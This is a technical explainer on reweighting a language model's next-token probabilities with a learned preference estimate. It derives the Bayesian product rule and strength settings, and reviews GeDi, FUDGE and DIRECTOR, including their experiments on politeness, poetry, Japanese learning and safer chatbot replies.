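# Steering a language model with a learned per-token preference head

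## How a next-token distribution is reweighted by a preference probability

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary of many thousands. A separate program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. To make the text polite, safe or on topic, people can train the model further, which changes its weights, or leave the weights alone and change the probabilities just before each pick.

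In the second route, the program takes an estimate, for each candidate token, of the chance that the finished text will have the wanted property. It multiplies the model's probability for the token by that estimate, then rescales the products so that they add up to one. This rule follows from Bayes' theorem. Getting a good estimate is the hard part, and systems built on the rule differ mostly in how they get it. The reweighted distribution can also serve as a target for fine-tuning, so the two routes overlap.

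### From a prefix to a distribution

The prefix, written s, is the prompt together with the tokens generated so far. A neural network turns it into a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and an output head turns the hidden state into one score for each token in the vocabulary. An output head is usually a single layer of weights, small next to the rest of the network. Practitioners call the scores logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

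p(v|s) = exp(logit of v) / Σ exp(logit of w), where the sum runs over every token w

The simplest way to generate text from the base distribution p(v|s) is to draw a token, append it, and repeat until an end marker is drawn. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) call this ancestral sampling in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of generation methods. The probability of a whole text is the product of its step probabilities, so ancestral sampling produces each text with the probability the model assigns to it. Other procedures alter the distribution before drawing. For example, temperature sampling divides all the logits by a chosen number, and a number below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely tokens.

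*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a language model produces a whole distribution over next tokens, rather than predicting the best next word as is commonly said. Choosing a token from that distribution is a separate step, and preference reweighting is applied before it.

A preference head adds a second set of scores for the next token. In *DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022), the head is a second output layer beside the language model's usual one. It also produces one number per vocabulary token, but passes each number separately through a sigmoid, a function that maps any value to between 0 and 1. Because sigmoid outputs don't have to sum to 1 as softmax outputs do, they can all be 0.95 at once, as they should when nearly every candidate is safe.

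### The product rule

A preference label is a yes-or-no judgment of a finished text, such as whether it is polite or safe. The preference probability h(v|s) is the chance that the finished text will be labeled yes if token v follows the prefix s and the base model writes the rest. The prefix value V(s) is the same chance before the next token is chosen.

The aim is to draw the next token as if it were already known that the text will end with a yes. Bayes' theorem gives the distribution:

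P(v | s, yes) = P(v | s) × P(yes | s, v) / P(yes | s)

All three quantities on the right already have names, so the rule becomes:

q(v|s) = p(v|s) × h(v|s) / V(s)

In Bayesian terms, p is the prior, h is the likelihood, q is the posterior and V(s) is the normaliser, or evidence. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues, 2025) uses the same names for the corresponding quantities over whole strings. V(s) is the average of h under the base distribution, so a program can compute it by adding up the products p(v|s)h(v|s) for all candidates. Because V(s) is the same for every candidate, the formula is usually shortened to q(v|s) ∝ p(v|s)h(v|s), where ∝ means "proportional to". *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) and *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) both build on this factorisation.

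In this example, the prefix is "Your question is" and the wanted property is politeness. The vocabulary has only three tokens to keep the sums short, and the numbers are invented.

| Next token | p | h | p × h | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| silly | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.154 |
| fair | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.615 |
| excellent | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.231 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | 0.39 | 1.000 |

The products sum to 0.39, which is V(s), the probability that the base model would finish politely from here without steering. "Excellent" has the highest preference probability, but "fair" has the highest probability after reweighting because the base model gives it three times the probability of "excellent". "Silly" keeps about 15 percent because one in ten of the base model's texts that continue from it is still polite (for example, "silly only in the sense that nobody else dared to ask it"), and the reweighted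 distribution should include those texts.

If the program steered only this step and the base model generated the rest, the chance of a polite text would rise from 39 to about 72 percent, the average of h under the new distribution. The remaining 28 points must come from steering the later steps.

### Why the steps add up to the right texts

With an exact h, reweighting one token at a time is equivalent to conditioning whole texts on the label. This is because h(v|s) equals V(sv), the value of the prefix s after v is added. The rule therefore multiplies each base probability by V(sv) / V(s). *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) proves that this gives the exact conditional distribution of the next token and identifies it as a case of Doob's h-transform, a construction for conditioning random processes on a future event.

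Now multiply the steps together for a text of n tokens. Write V₀ for the value of the prompt, V₁ for the value after one token, and so on:

q(text) = p(text) × (V₁/V₀) × (V₂/V₁) × … × (Vₙ/Vₙ₋₁) = p(text) × Vₙ / V₀

Each intermediate value appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels, leaving only Vₙ and V₀. Nothing is uncertain after the last token, so Vₙ is the label, 1 for yes and 0 for no. V₀ is the fraction of the base model's texts from this prompt that are labeled yes. A no-text therefore gets probability zero, and a yes-text gets its base probability divided by V₀. The result is the base model's distribution with the no-texts removed and the relative frequencies of the yes-texts unchanged.

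Rejection sampling is a much simpler way to draw from that distribution. The base model writes complete texts until one gets a yes, and the rest are discarded. This takes about 2.6 drafts on average at V₀ = 0.39 and a thousand at V₀ = 0.001, which is why Yang and Klein mention the method mainly to dismiss it as inefficient. An exact h would give the same distribution of texts without discarding any drafts.

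In *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*, Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022) derive the same reweighting rule by finding the distribution that produces only yes-texts and otherwise stays as close as possible to the base model in KL divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another). They also bound how far the resulting texts can drift when h is only an estimate.

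And in practice it is only an estimate. As Weng and colleagues write it out, the exact preference probability is a sum over all possible continuations, each weighted by its base probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and twenty tokens still to come, that makes about 10⁹⁴ terms. A recursion shortens the formula. The value of a prefix is the average of the values one token later,

V(s) = Σ p(v|s) × V(sv),

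so in principle one could start from the finished texts and work backwards. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, derive this recursion for what they call optimal twist functions, which are prefix values up to a constant factor, and then train a network to approximate them because the true ones are out of reach. *LatticeBridge* (2026), which deals with texts that must satisfy a formal constraint, writes down the same backward recursion and runs into the same wall: its language model's internal state varies continuously, so there is no finite table to fill in.

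### Judging the text so far is a different thing

An easier alternative to h is a classifier that scores the text as it stands, up to and including the candidate token. For some properties its scores differ little from h's, but often the difference is large. An example with two tokens is enough to show this.

Alpay and Senturk's example comes from grammar-constrained decoding, where a program blocks every token that would make the output invalid, for instance as computer code. The label is therefore "valid", and the only valid texts in the example are "a" and "ba". The base model starts with "a" with probability 0.6 and with "b" with probability 0.4. After "a", it stops with probability 0.1 and otherwise adds another "a", which makes the text invalid. After "b", it adds "a" with probability 0.01 and then stops. Otherwise it adds a second "b", which also makes the text invalid.

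A check on the text so far allows both a and b as the first token, since each can still lead to a valid text, so b keeps its probability of 0.4. At the second step the check blocks invalid continuations, and 40 percent of outputs are "ba". The preference probabilities are 0.1 for a and 0.01 for b. Multiplying them by the model's probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.06 and 0.004, so b should have probability 0.004/0.064 = 0.0625. The check therefore produces only valid outputs but makes "ba" more than six times too common.

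Other work on constrained decoding finds the same fault. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), 17 valid strings are equally likely under the base model, so each should be sampled with probability 1/17, but step-by-step blocking makes their probabilities unequal. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves the general point for a pipeline widely used in production, which samples from the product of the separately corrected steps rather than from the base model's distribution restricted to valid outputs.

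Yang and Klein's predictor reads a prefix and forecasts the label of the completed text, which they regard as the main difference between their method and earlier weighted decoding. Grammar is the clearest example, because a parser can determine whether a text is valid. Politeness works the same way, but the probabilities are less clear-cut. A classifier that judges only the present text would accept "Frankly," as polite, but many texts that open with it turn out to be impolite.

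### Steering strength

Users tend to want a dial. The commonest one is a power on the preference probability,

q(v|s) ∝ p(v|s) × h(v|s)^β

with β as the steering strength. At β = 0 the preference estimate drops out and ordinary decoding returns. At β = 1 this is the product rule. Arora and colleagues leave the power adjustable at generation time. *GeDi* (2020) uses a power above 1, reports that this weighting mattered most for control, and describes its heuristics as "not necessarily optimal".

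The other common dial is the exponential tilt, which multiplies p(v|s) by exp(λ × score), where λ is the strength. With h as the score and the same three tokens, the rules compare like this:

| Rule | silly | fair | excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Product rule | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| Power, β = 2 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Exponential tilt, λ = 2 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.21 |

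A strength of 2 has quite different effects under the two rules because the power responds to ratios of h and the tilt to differences. If h lies between 0 and 1, a tilt of strength 2 changes the odds between two tokens by at most a factor of e², about 7.4. A token that is certain to ruin the text (h = 0) therefore keeps some of its probability under the tilt, whereas the power reduces it to zero. Since h^β equals exp(β log h), the power is itself a tilt whose score is the logarithm of h. Welleck and colleagues present the tilt in its usual setting, where the score is a reward for the whole text and the tilt gives the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence from the base model.

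When β is high enough, h alone determines which token is most likely. In the example, "excellent" becomes more likely than "fair" once β exceeds about 9.3, even though the base model assigns it only a third as much probability.

Any power β other than 1 also breaks the cancellation. With β = 1, the normaliser at each step is V(s), which cancels the V(s) in the previous step's numerator. With β = 2, the previous numerator contributes V(s)², but the normaliser is the average of h². This average equals V(s)², the square of the average, only if every possible candidate has the same h. Otherwise, each step leaves a factor that depends on the prefix.

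For the texts "a" and "ba", applying a power of 2 to the yes-or-no labels of the finished texts would change nothing, because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, so "ba" would keep its correct probability of 0.0625. Squaring h at each step instead gives products of 0.006 and 0.00004, and the probability of "ba" falls to 0.0066, nearly ten times too low. This happens because the step-by-step power lowers the probability of a text that passes through a risky prefix, even when the finished text is valid. Blocking invalid tokens made "ba" too common, because it treats every non-zero h alike, as a power of almost zero would.

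Several papers make the same point about temperature sampling, which raises p to a power at each step: the result differs from raising the probability of the whole text to that power. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof, based on the fact that the step-by-step version divides by a product of normalisers that changes from text to text, while the whole-text version divides by one constant. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) calls the belief that the two agree "a common misconception", and *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) constructs two-token texts for which the two distributions hardly overlap. A similar problem occurs in masked diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out tokens over several rounds. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) finds that their guided samples depart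 from the intended tilted distribution at every positive guidance strength.

Yang and Klein note that scaling their predictor's output would be trivial, but they don't do it because it departs from the Bayesian factorisation. This is consistent if h is accurate. Learned estimates often aren't, and raising h to a power above 1 may partly correct an estimate that varies too little across tokens. But the power then corrects the errors of a particular estimator, so there is little reason to expect the best value to carry over to another model or another kind of prompt.

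Meng and colleagues give an exact way to adjust the strength of the steering, in which the user chooses the share r of texts that should carry the label, say 80 percent about sport. Each text with the label then counts r/V₀ times its base probability, and each text without it counts (1−r)/(1−V₀) times. A candidate token's weight is h times the first factor plus 1−h times the second. If the three-token example is the first step of a text, so that V₀ = 0.39, then r = 0.8 gives factors of about 2.05 and 0.33 and a next-token distribution of about (0.30, 0.51, 0.19). The cancellation still holds because the weight is still a true average over finished texts. An exponential tilt gives the same reweighting when the score is the label of the finished text. In this example, the ratio of the two factors is about 6.3, which corresponds to a tilt of strength 1.83. Because r is a share, it can't exceed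 1, where the method becomes the product rule. Meng and colleagues use only r = 1 in their own work.

### When all candidates are about equally safe

Halving every h in the example also halves each product and their sum, so the posterior doesn't change. The same is true of any positive factor common to all candidates.

The rule therefore barely changes the distribution when the candidates are almost equally safe. With h = (0.98, 0.99, 1.00), the base distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) becomes about (0.597, 0.302, 0.102). With h = (0.098, 0.099, 0.100), the result is exactly the same, although nine texts in ten will now end badly. Alpay and Senturk prove that rescaling the probabilities of the admissible tokens by a common factor gives the exact conditional distribution only if all those tokens have equal h. They also show that the KL divergence between the rescaled and exact distributions is at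 most the logarithm of the largest h divided by the smallest. For h between 0.98 and 1.00, this bound is 0.02.

Reweighting by h barely separates safer candidates from riskier ones when harmful endings are rare, as they are under a well-behaved model, because most values of h are then near 1. For example, a candidate with a 2 percent risk of harm is a hundred times as dangerous as one with a 0.02 percent risk, but their preference probabilities are 0.98 and 0.9998. This is not a problem if h is exact, because the correction comes later, at the token that determines whether the ending is harmful, where h drops towards zero for one candidate but not for the others. A learned estimate of h has to capture that drop, and at earlier tokens its errors can easily be larger than the differences it is supposed to measure. The posterior also doesn't show when a prefix is likely to end badly whichever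 token comes next, because the rescaling divides out V(s), which contains that information.

### Two other uses of the name

"Direct preference heads" score complete answers rather than possible next tokens. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024), in *Would I Lie To You?*, attach a small reward head to a language model with 551 million parameters. The head takes the hidden state at the last token of a complete answer, passes it through a further small layer and reduces it to a single score. The model writes several answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score, so the reward doesn't change the next-token probabilities during generation. Their conference slides also allow for one vector per token, but the head would still give only one score for each position in an existing text, whereas the product rule needs a score for every token that could come next.

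*Preference Heads in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "preference heads" to mean certain attention heads, the network components that carry information from one token position to another. The researchers switch off attention heads one at a time and measure how much worse the model then predicts text that a given user wrote. They take the heads whose removal hurts prediction most to be where the user's preferences are located. To steer the model, they run it with and without those heads and amplify the difference between the two sets of logits. The procedure does not estimate the probability that a finished text will earn a label. In tests of personalised writing, two of the three models produced their best headlines, measured by word overlap, with this method, but all three produced their worst scholarly titles with it.

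## GeDi and FUDGE (2020–2021): a separate model supplies the preference probability

An ordinary text classifier reads one text and returns one probability. Using one to compute h(v|s) for every candidate token would require appending each token to the prefix and running the classifier on each result. The GPT-2 models of the time had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each token of output would require about 50,000 runs. GeDi and FUDGE both keep the base model frozen and take h from a second, smaller model, but they avoid this many runs in different ways.

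An earlier method, PPLM, changes the model's hidden states instead of scoring candidate tokens. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, attached a small classifier to GPT-2's hidden states. Before each token, their program calculates which change to the stored hidden states would make the wanted label more likely, takes 3 to 10 small steps in that direction, and has the model compute its next-token distribution from the altered states. On their own, these steps soon lead to unrealistic text that fools the classifier, so the program also penalises KL divergence from the base distribution and blends the base and altered distributions before drawing a token. PPLM is slow and needs access to the model's internals, but it became the standard baseline for later systems.

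### GeDi: two sets of token probabilities

GeDi's second model is itself a language model, fine-tuned on texts that each carry their label at the front. At every step the program runs it twice on the same prefix, once with the wanted label and once with the unwanted one. Each run gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Writing these as p₊(v|s) and p₋(v|s), Bayes' rule turns them into a label probability:

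P(yes|s,v) = P(yes|s) p₊(v|s) / [P(yes|s) p₊(v|s) + P(no|s) p₋(v|s)]

The term P(yes|s) comes from the same calculation on the tokens already written. Two passes through a small model therefore score all 50,000 candidates. With invented numbers for the politeness example, and a prefix that so far fits both labels equally well, the calculation looks like this:

| Next token | p₊ (polite) | p₋ (impolite) | Label probability |
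|---|---|---|---|
| silly | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.125 |
| fair | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.714 |
| excellent | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.800 |

Multiplying by the base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rescaling gives about 0.20, 0.58 and 0.22.

This is a forecast of the finished text, because the probability of a prefix under the polite label is the total probability of all polite texts that begin with it. A perfect small model would give the share of polite texts among all labeled training texts with that beginning. But h is defined by what the base model would write, which may differ from the training texts.

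GeDi also deliberately departs from the formula. It divides the accumulated log-probabilities by the length of the text, so each token moves the label probability less as the text grows, and then raises the result to a high power. The default power is 30. In the table above, that would give "excellent" about 91 percent and "fair" most of the rest, even with "silly" excluded.

*GeDi* argues that steering is especially needed because the data used to train large models usually contain a good deal of toxicity and hate. But Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) showed in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* that the label probabilities are only as good as the labels. They tested GeDi, PPLM and two other methods, measuring perplexity, which is lower the more probability a language model assigns to a text, on harmless tweets in African-American English and on their equivalents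 in White-Aligned English. Unsteered GPT-2 had about three times the perplexity on the African-American versions. As they turned up GeDi's power, the ratio rose to about 400. They had to keep the power low for their main comparison because the perplexities were nearly infinite at the default of 30.

Crowdworkers then compared continuations of 100 half-finished tweets. All the methods reduced toxicity, but more than 80 percent of the annotators found GeDi's text less on topic than plain GPT-2's, and this effect was worse for prompts in African-American English. Xu and colleagues trace the gap to the training labels. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mark it as toxic, and many toxic comments mention the minorities they attack, so identity words also become associated with toxicity. The other methods used the same labels and showed the same bias, so the product rule isn't the cause,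 but it applies the error at every token, and a high power amplifies it.

### FUDGE: a classifier trained on unfinished texts

FUDGE's second model is a classifier that learns to predict a whole text's label from a prefix. Each prefix of a labeled text becomes a training example with the label of the whole text. Suppose the training set consists of "Thanks for waiting", labeled polite, and "Thanks for nothing", labeled impolite. "Thanks for" then appears once with each label, so the best estimate of its probability of being labeled polite is 0.5. With many texts, the best prediction for any prefix is the share of texts starting with it that have the desired label. If the texts come from the base model, that share is the prefix value.

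To generate a token, the program takes the 200 most likely tokens from the base distribution and appends each one to the prefix. All other tokens get probability zero. The program then runs the classifier on the 200 results, applies the product rule, draws a token and starts again. In their topic experiment, Yang and Klein got a success score of 0.54 with 100 candidates, 0.59 with 200 and 0.61 with 400, so the limit of 200 seems to lower the score only slightly.

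FUDGE's classifiers are small recurrent networks, mostly three layers deep, which keeps 200 runs per token manageable. The runs still add significant computation, and Arora and colleagues later found FUDGE much slower than their built-in head.

FUDGE's classifier forecasts how the text will continue, so it can favor a word because of what is likely to follow. In one example, the topic was space, defined only by a list of words, and the text began "The issue focused on". FUDGE continued with a plot "about a mysterious ship that would land on Earth". "Ship" isn't on the list, but "Earth" is, and texts that mention a mysterious ship often mention Earth soon afterwards, so the classifier gave "ship" a high score. A method that rewards only listed words would not have favored "ship". In another example, a line of verse had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables, "clear"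 would have come too early, so FUDGE produced "pretty" first, and the line ended "That's pretty clear."

### Couplets, topics and translations

Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on three tasks. In the first, the program received the first line of the final couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had to write the second. A rule-based checker counted a line as successful if it had ten syllables in iambic meter, rhymed with the first line and ended a sentence. Yang and Klein trained the classifiers on 10 million texts sampled from the base model, GPT-2 Medium. These texts contained essentially no correct couplets.

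| Source of the second line | Success | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, unsteered | 0 | 44.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium, fine-tuned | 0.21 | 55.8 |
| PPLM | 0 | 60.8 |
| FUDGE | 0.44 | 70.9 |
| Shakespeare | 0.45 | 333.8 |

FUDGE succeeded twice as often as fine-tuning, but had the worst perplexity of the four automatic methods. Some of the extra perplexity would remain even with an exact h, because GPT-2 so rarely produces lines that scan and rhyme that any method has to choose improbable ones. Shakespeare's perplexity also suggests caution about using perplexity to measure quality here. His success score is low because the checker rejects loose rhymes, dropped syllables and words missing from a modern pronouncing dictionary.

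PPLM's score of zero is weak evidence about gradient-based steering in general. Its classifiers for meter and rhyme were very poor, perhaps because their input, GPT-2's last hidden layer, doesn't hold that information in an accessible form. FUDGE's classifiers take the text itself as input.

The topic experiment covered seven topics and 20 neutral openings, with three 80-token samples for each pair. The success score was the average number of different topic-related words in an output, excluding words on the list given to the method. FUDGE scored 0.59, PPLM 0.48 and unsteered GPT-2 0.22. A simple method that adds a fixed bonus to each listed word scored 0.14, because it tended to repeat the list. FUDGE's lead over PPLM was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), but human judges comparing the two directly marked 74 percent of FUDGE's outputs as on topic, against 45 percent of PPLM's.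 They rated the two about equally fluent. FUDGE generated all 420 texts in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours.

In the third task, a translation model turned transcripts of informal Spanish conversations into English, and FUDGE had to make the English more formal. The gains were small. On average, a separate classifier gave FUDGE's translations a 51 percent probability of being formal, up from 45 percent without FUDGE, and the BLEU score, which measures word overlap with reference translations, rose from 17.0 to 18.0. With a translation model fine-tuned on such conversations, formality rose from 41 to 48 percent and BLEU hardly changed. Many of the edits only corrected punctuation or capital letters. When a second model instead rewrote the finished translations in a formal style, formality reached 96 percent, but BLEU fell to 7.9 because the rewriting lost much of the meaning. FUDGE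 protects against this loss by multiplying its formality predictions by the base model's probabilities at every step.

The formality classifier was trained on separate English texts, not on the translation model's output, so its estimates reflected different texts from the ones it steered. Meng and colleagues later objected to this mismatch.

### Adding up several labels

For the couplets, Yang and Klein trained separate classifiers for meter, rhyme and sentence ending, and added the logarithms of all three outputs to the base model's logits. Adding logarithms multiplies probabilities, so for two labels A and B the rule is

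q(v|s) ∝ p(v|s) × P(A|s,v) × P(B|s,v)

This is correct if the labels are conditionally independent, meaning that once the text so far is known, learning whether the finished text has A tells nothing more about whether it has B. *Palette of Language Models* (2025) writes the condition for a pair of attributes as an equation between token probabilities. With the prefix understood throughout, it is

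P(v|A,B) × P(v) = P(v|A) × P(v|B)

For a single step, a condition slightly weaker than independence between the labels is enough. If the true joint probability differs from the product by the same factor for every candidate token, rescaling cancels that factor. The product gives the wrong token probabilities when the labels tend to occur together after one candidate and tend not to after another.

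Suppose a reply should be both brief and polite, and the base model gives "No" and "Thanks" equal probability. After "No", half of the finished replies are brief ("No.") and the other half are polite ("No, I'm afraid we've sold the last one"), but none are both. After "Thanks", 40 percent are both and the rest are neither. Multiplying the probability of brevity by the probability of politeness gives 0.25 for "No" and 0.16 for "Thanks", so the rule picks "No" 61 percent of the time, when it should never pick it. The mistake shows up at the token after "No", where a full stop rules out politeness and a comma rules out brevity, so every product is zero.

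Yang and Klein expected meter, rhyme and sentence ending to be roughly independent, which seems reasonable. They were less sure about the words in their topic lists, whose independence they said "may be imperfect". For example, a text that mentions a rocket is more likely to mention an orbit.

Later experiments showed that combining labels is hard, though none of them shows that the independence assumption is the cause. In *A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* (2022), the baseline methods lost 0.7 to 33.0 points per attribute when they had to produce several attributes at once. *Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space* (2022) reports that GeDi lost control and fluency, while detoxification suffered little in any method because it is compatible with most other attributes.

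*Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation with Disentangled Counterfactual Augmentation* (2024) reports the clearest imbalance. When asked for non-toxic text with a given sentiment and topic, GeDi achieved the requested sentiment 94.6 percent of the time if it was negative, but only 52.4 percent if it was positive. PPLM had a wider gap, 90.1 against 37.0 percent, so the correlation between sentiment and topic in the training data probably explains much of the imbalance.

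### A strength setting under another name

Although Yang and Klein declined to scale their classifiers' outputs, their topic experiment has a dial all the same. A text can be about space without using every word on the list, so they assume that a random selection of λ words has to appear, out of N in total. What they add to each logit is

(λ/N) × Σ log P(word appears later), summed over the list

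For a list of 100 words and λ = 4, this raises each word's probability to the power 0.04, and doubling λ doubles the power. When Yang and Klein raised λ from 2 to 4 to 8, the success score rose from 0.49 to 0.59 to 0.76, but perplexity also rose, from 38.6 to 40.7 to 56.5. Any strength setting produces this trade-off. The formula also only approximates their own assumption. An exact version would average the probabilities over all possible selections, but this one averages their logarithms, which gives a single very unlikely word too much influence.

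### A chatbot for beginners in Japanese (2025)

*Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch, 2025) applied FUDGE to a much larger model, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, so that beginners could practise Japanese conversation. The classifier reads the start of a sentence and predicts which of five official difficulty levels the complete sentence will have. The program scores the 50 most likely tokens at each step.

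They did use a strength setting, and they set it high. The final logit is 0.8 times the classifier's score for the target level plus 0.2 times the base model's logit. If that score is read as log h, the rule becomes p^0.2 × h^0.8, which weakens the base model's influence as well as favouring the classifier. A token that the base model rated a thousand times less likely than another becomes only about four times less likely before h is applied. The shortlist of 50 probably keeps this from ruining the text, as the researchers suspect. Fluency fell sharply when the strength setting was above 0.9.

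Six university students, most of them beginners, talked to four versions of the chatbot and marked what they couldn't understand. Each student judged six replies per version.

| Method | Replies understood | Words not understood | Naturalness (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 39.4% | 17.2% | 5.67 |
| Detailed prompt | 58.3% | 11.0% | 6.50 |
| Easiest of five replies | 58.3% | 12.1% | 7.50 |
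| FUDGE | 83.3% | 8.0% | 7.33 |

FUDGE's lead over the next best methods was nine replies out of 36 per version, from only six people. Its lead was smaller in 75 simulated conversations between two models, where 13.3 percent of its words were above the target level, against 14.4 percent with the detailed prompt. Those conversations covered all five levels, and few words can be too hard at the advanced levels, which may partly explain the smaller lead.

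Prompting alone may not be enough. In the students' conversations, the chatbot drifted back towards near-native Japanese over six turns when it was only prompted, while with FUDGE, which applies a correction at every token, it stayed at the same level. Jin and colleagues also tested the prompts on GPT-4, but they didn't test FUDGE there because it needs access to the model's next-token distribution.

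## DIRECTOR (2022): a second output head trained with the language model

DIRECTOR's preference head is part of the language model, so it scores the whole vocabulary in one pass, whereas FUDGE has to run its classifier once for every candidate token. Arora and colleagues at Meta tested DIRECTOR mainly on a chatbot that tended to respond abusively to abusive messages.

### One network, two heads

The two heads share one transformer. The preference head multiplies the transformer's hidden state by its own weight matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token, then applies a sigmoid to each result to estimate h(v|s).

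Each candidate has its own row in the table, so a single multiplication scores all of them. GPT-2 Medium has roughly 350 million weights, a hidden state of 1,024 numbers, and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so the second head adds about 51 million weights. The proportional increase is smaller in larger models.

To choose a token, the program applies the product rule with a power on h:

q(v|s) ∝ p(v|s) × h(v|s)^γ

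Here γ is the steering strength, written β above.

Training uses ordinary text for the language-model head and labeled text for the preference head. The joint loss is

L = L_LM + γ_train × L_class

L_LM is the usual language-modeling loss, the negative log of the probability the model assigned to each actual next token. L_class is the loss on the labels. It is −log h(v|s) for each token v in a text labeled yes and −log(1 − h(v|s)) for each token in a text labeled no. Training alternates between batches of ordinary text and batches of labeled text, and each batch updates the whole network, including the shared transformer. Arora and colleagues use γ for both the training weight and the steering strength, but they set the two separately. Their best safety model had a training weight of 0.2 and a steering strength of 5. For contradictions the values were 0.5 and 1.

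In the safety and contradiction data, each label applies to a whole text, and DIRECTOR copies it to every token. FUDGE's classifier is trained the same way, so in principle the two methods learn the same estimate.

The format of the safety training data makes it doubtful that the head learned to forecast. The chatbot's encoder reads the incoming message, and its decoder writes the reply. Most of the labeled examples were single comments with no reply, so Arora and colleagues used each comment as both message and reply. The encoder had therefore read the entire comment before the head scored its first token, and the head could often tell the label without forecasting. In real use, the encoder reads only the other person's message. The researchers also tried leaving the message empty and using only longer conversations, but duplicating the comment worked best on their validation data.

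### Labels for one token in fifty thousand

At each position in a labeled text, only the token that occurred has a label. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the head produces a million outputs for a 20-token text, and the loss uses only 20 of them. Suppose the training data continue "You are" with "kind" in a safe text and "stupid" in an unsafe one. The data give no direct information about "purple" in that position, so its score depends on what its row of weights learned in other contexts. During generation, however, the program uses the scores of all the tokens.

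The remedy, which Arora and colleagues call explicit label normalization, pulls every unlabeled output towards 0.5 by penalizing its squared distance from that value. "Purple" then scores about 0.5, "kind" can rise towards 1 and "stupid" can fall towards 0.

This helped in the safety and contradiction tests, but it makes the scores harder to read as probabilities. If nearly every continuation is safe, the true h is close to 1 for nearly every token, including those that never appear in the training data. The penalty also acts on a token at every position where it doesn't occur. A safe token that often follows a given prefix can score near 1, while an equally safe but rare one stays near 0.5. At a steering strength of 5, a score of 1 gets 32 times the weight of a score of 0.5. The head may therefore favor common wording as well as safe wording.

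### Replies to hostile messages

In the main test, BlenderBot, a 400-million-parameter Meta chatbot trained on Reddit conversations, replied to toxic comments by Wikipedia users. Every steering method was trained on the same labeled safety data, and a separate classifier judged the replies. In the contradiction test, the bot had to continue a conversation without contradicting itself, and another classifier checked for contradictions.

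| Method | Safe replies | Seconds per example | Replies without contradiction | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, unsteered | 60.7% | 0.23 | 77.0% | 0.20 |
| Reranking | 74.6% | 0.25 | 87.0% | 0.20 |
| FUDGE | 62.8% | 1.99 | 88.0% | 7.35 |
| PACER | 73.1% | 3.73 | 91.5% | 7.56 |
| DIRECTOR | 90.3% | 0.32 | 92.1% | 0.19 |
| DIRECTOR with label normalization | 93.3% | 0.29 | 94.2% | 0.24 |

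In reranking, BlenderBot drafts several replies and a classifier picks one. PACER scores tokens during generation, as FUDGE does, and then also reranks the finished drafts. PACER nearly matched DIRECTOR on contradictions but took about 40 times as long.

DIRECTOR raised the safety score while handling ordinary conversation about as well as unsteered BlenderBot. On friendly chats, the word overlap between its replies and human ones was 0.156, against 0.159 for unsteered BlenderBot. With a 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot, DIRECTOR raised the safety score from 56.1 to 86.2 percent.

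The same safety classifier reranked the drafts and graded the replies. This should have favored reranking, yet reranking scored only 74.6 percent, so the classifier would have rejected every draft for about a quarter of the messages. Reranking can't help in those cases, but steering each token can still lead to a reply that the unsteered model would hardly ever write.

Human judges compared DIRECTOR with unsteered BlenderBot on 150 messages. They rated 107 of DIRECTOR's replies (71 percent) safe, against 54 of BlenderBot's (36 percent). They preferred DIRECTOR's reply 67 times and BlenderBot's 17 times, with 66 ties. The classifier also favored DIRECTOR, but it labeled a larger share of both models' replies safe, about 90 percent of DIRECTOR's and 61 percent of BlenderBot's on the full test set. The classifier seems to have been too lenient, so its scores are better for comparing methods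 than for estimating how often a reply is safe.

DIRECTOR often replied to abuse with an apology, such as "I'm sorry. I didn't mean to hurt your feelings." Arora and colleagues note that its replies could be generic or drift off topic, though they suggest this may be a good strategy with a hostile user.

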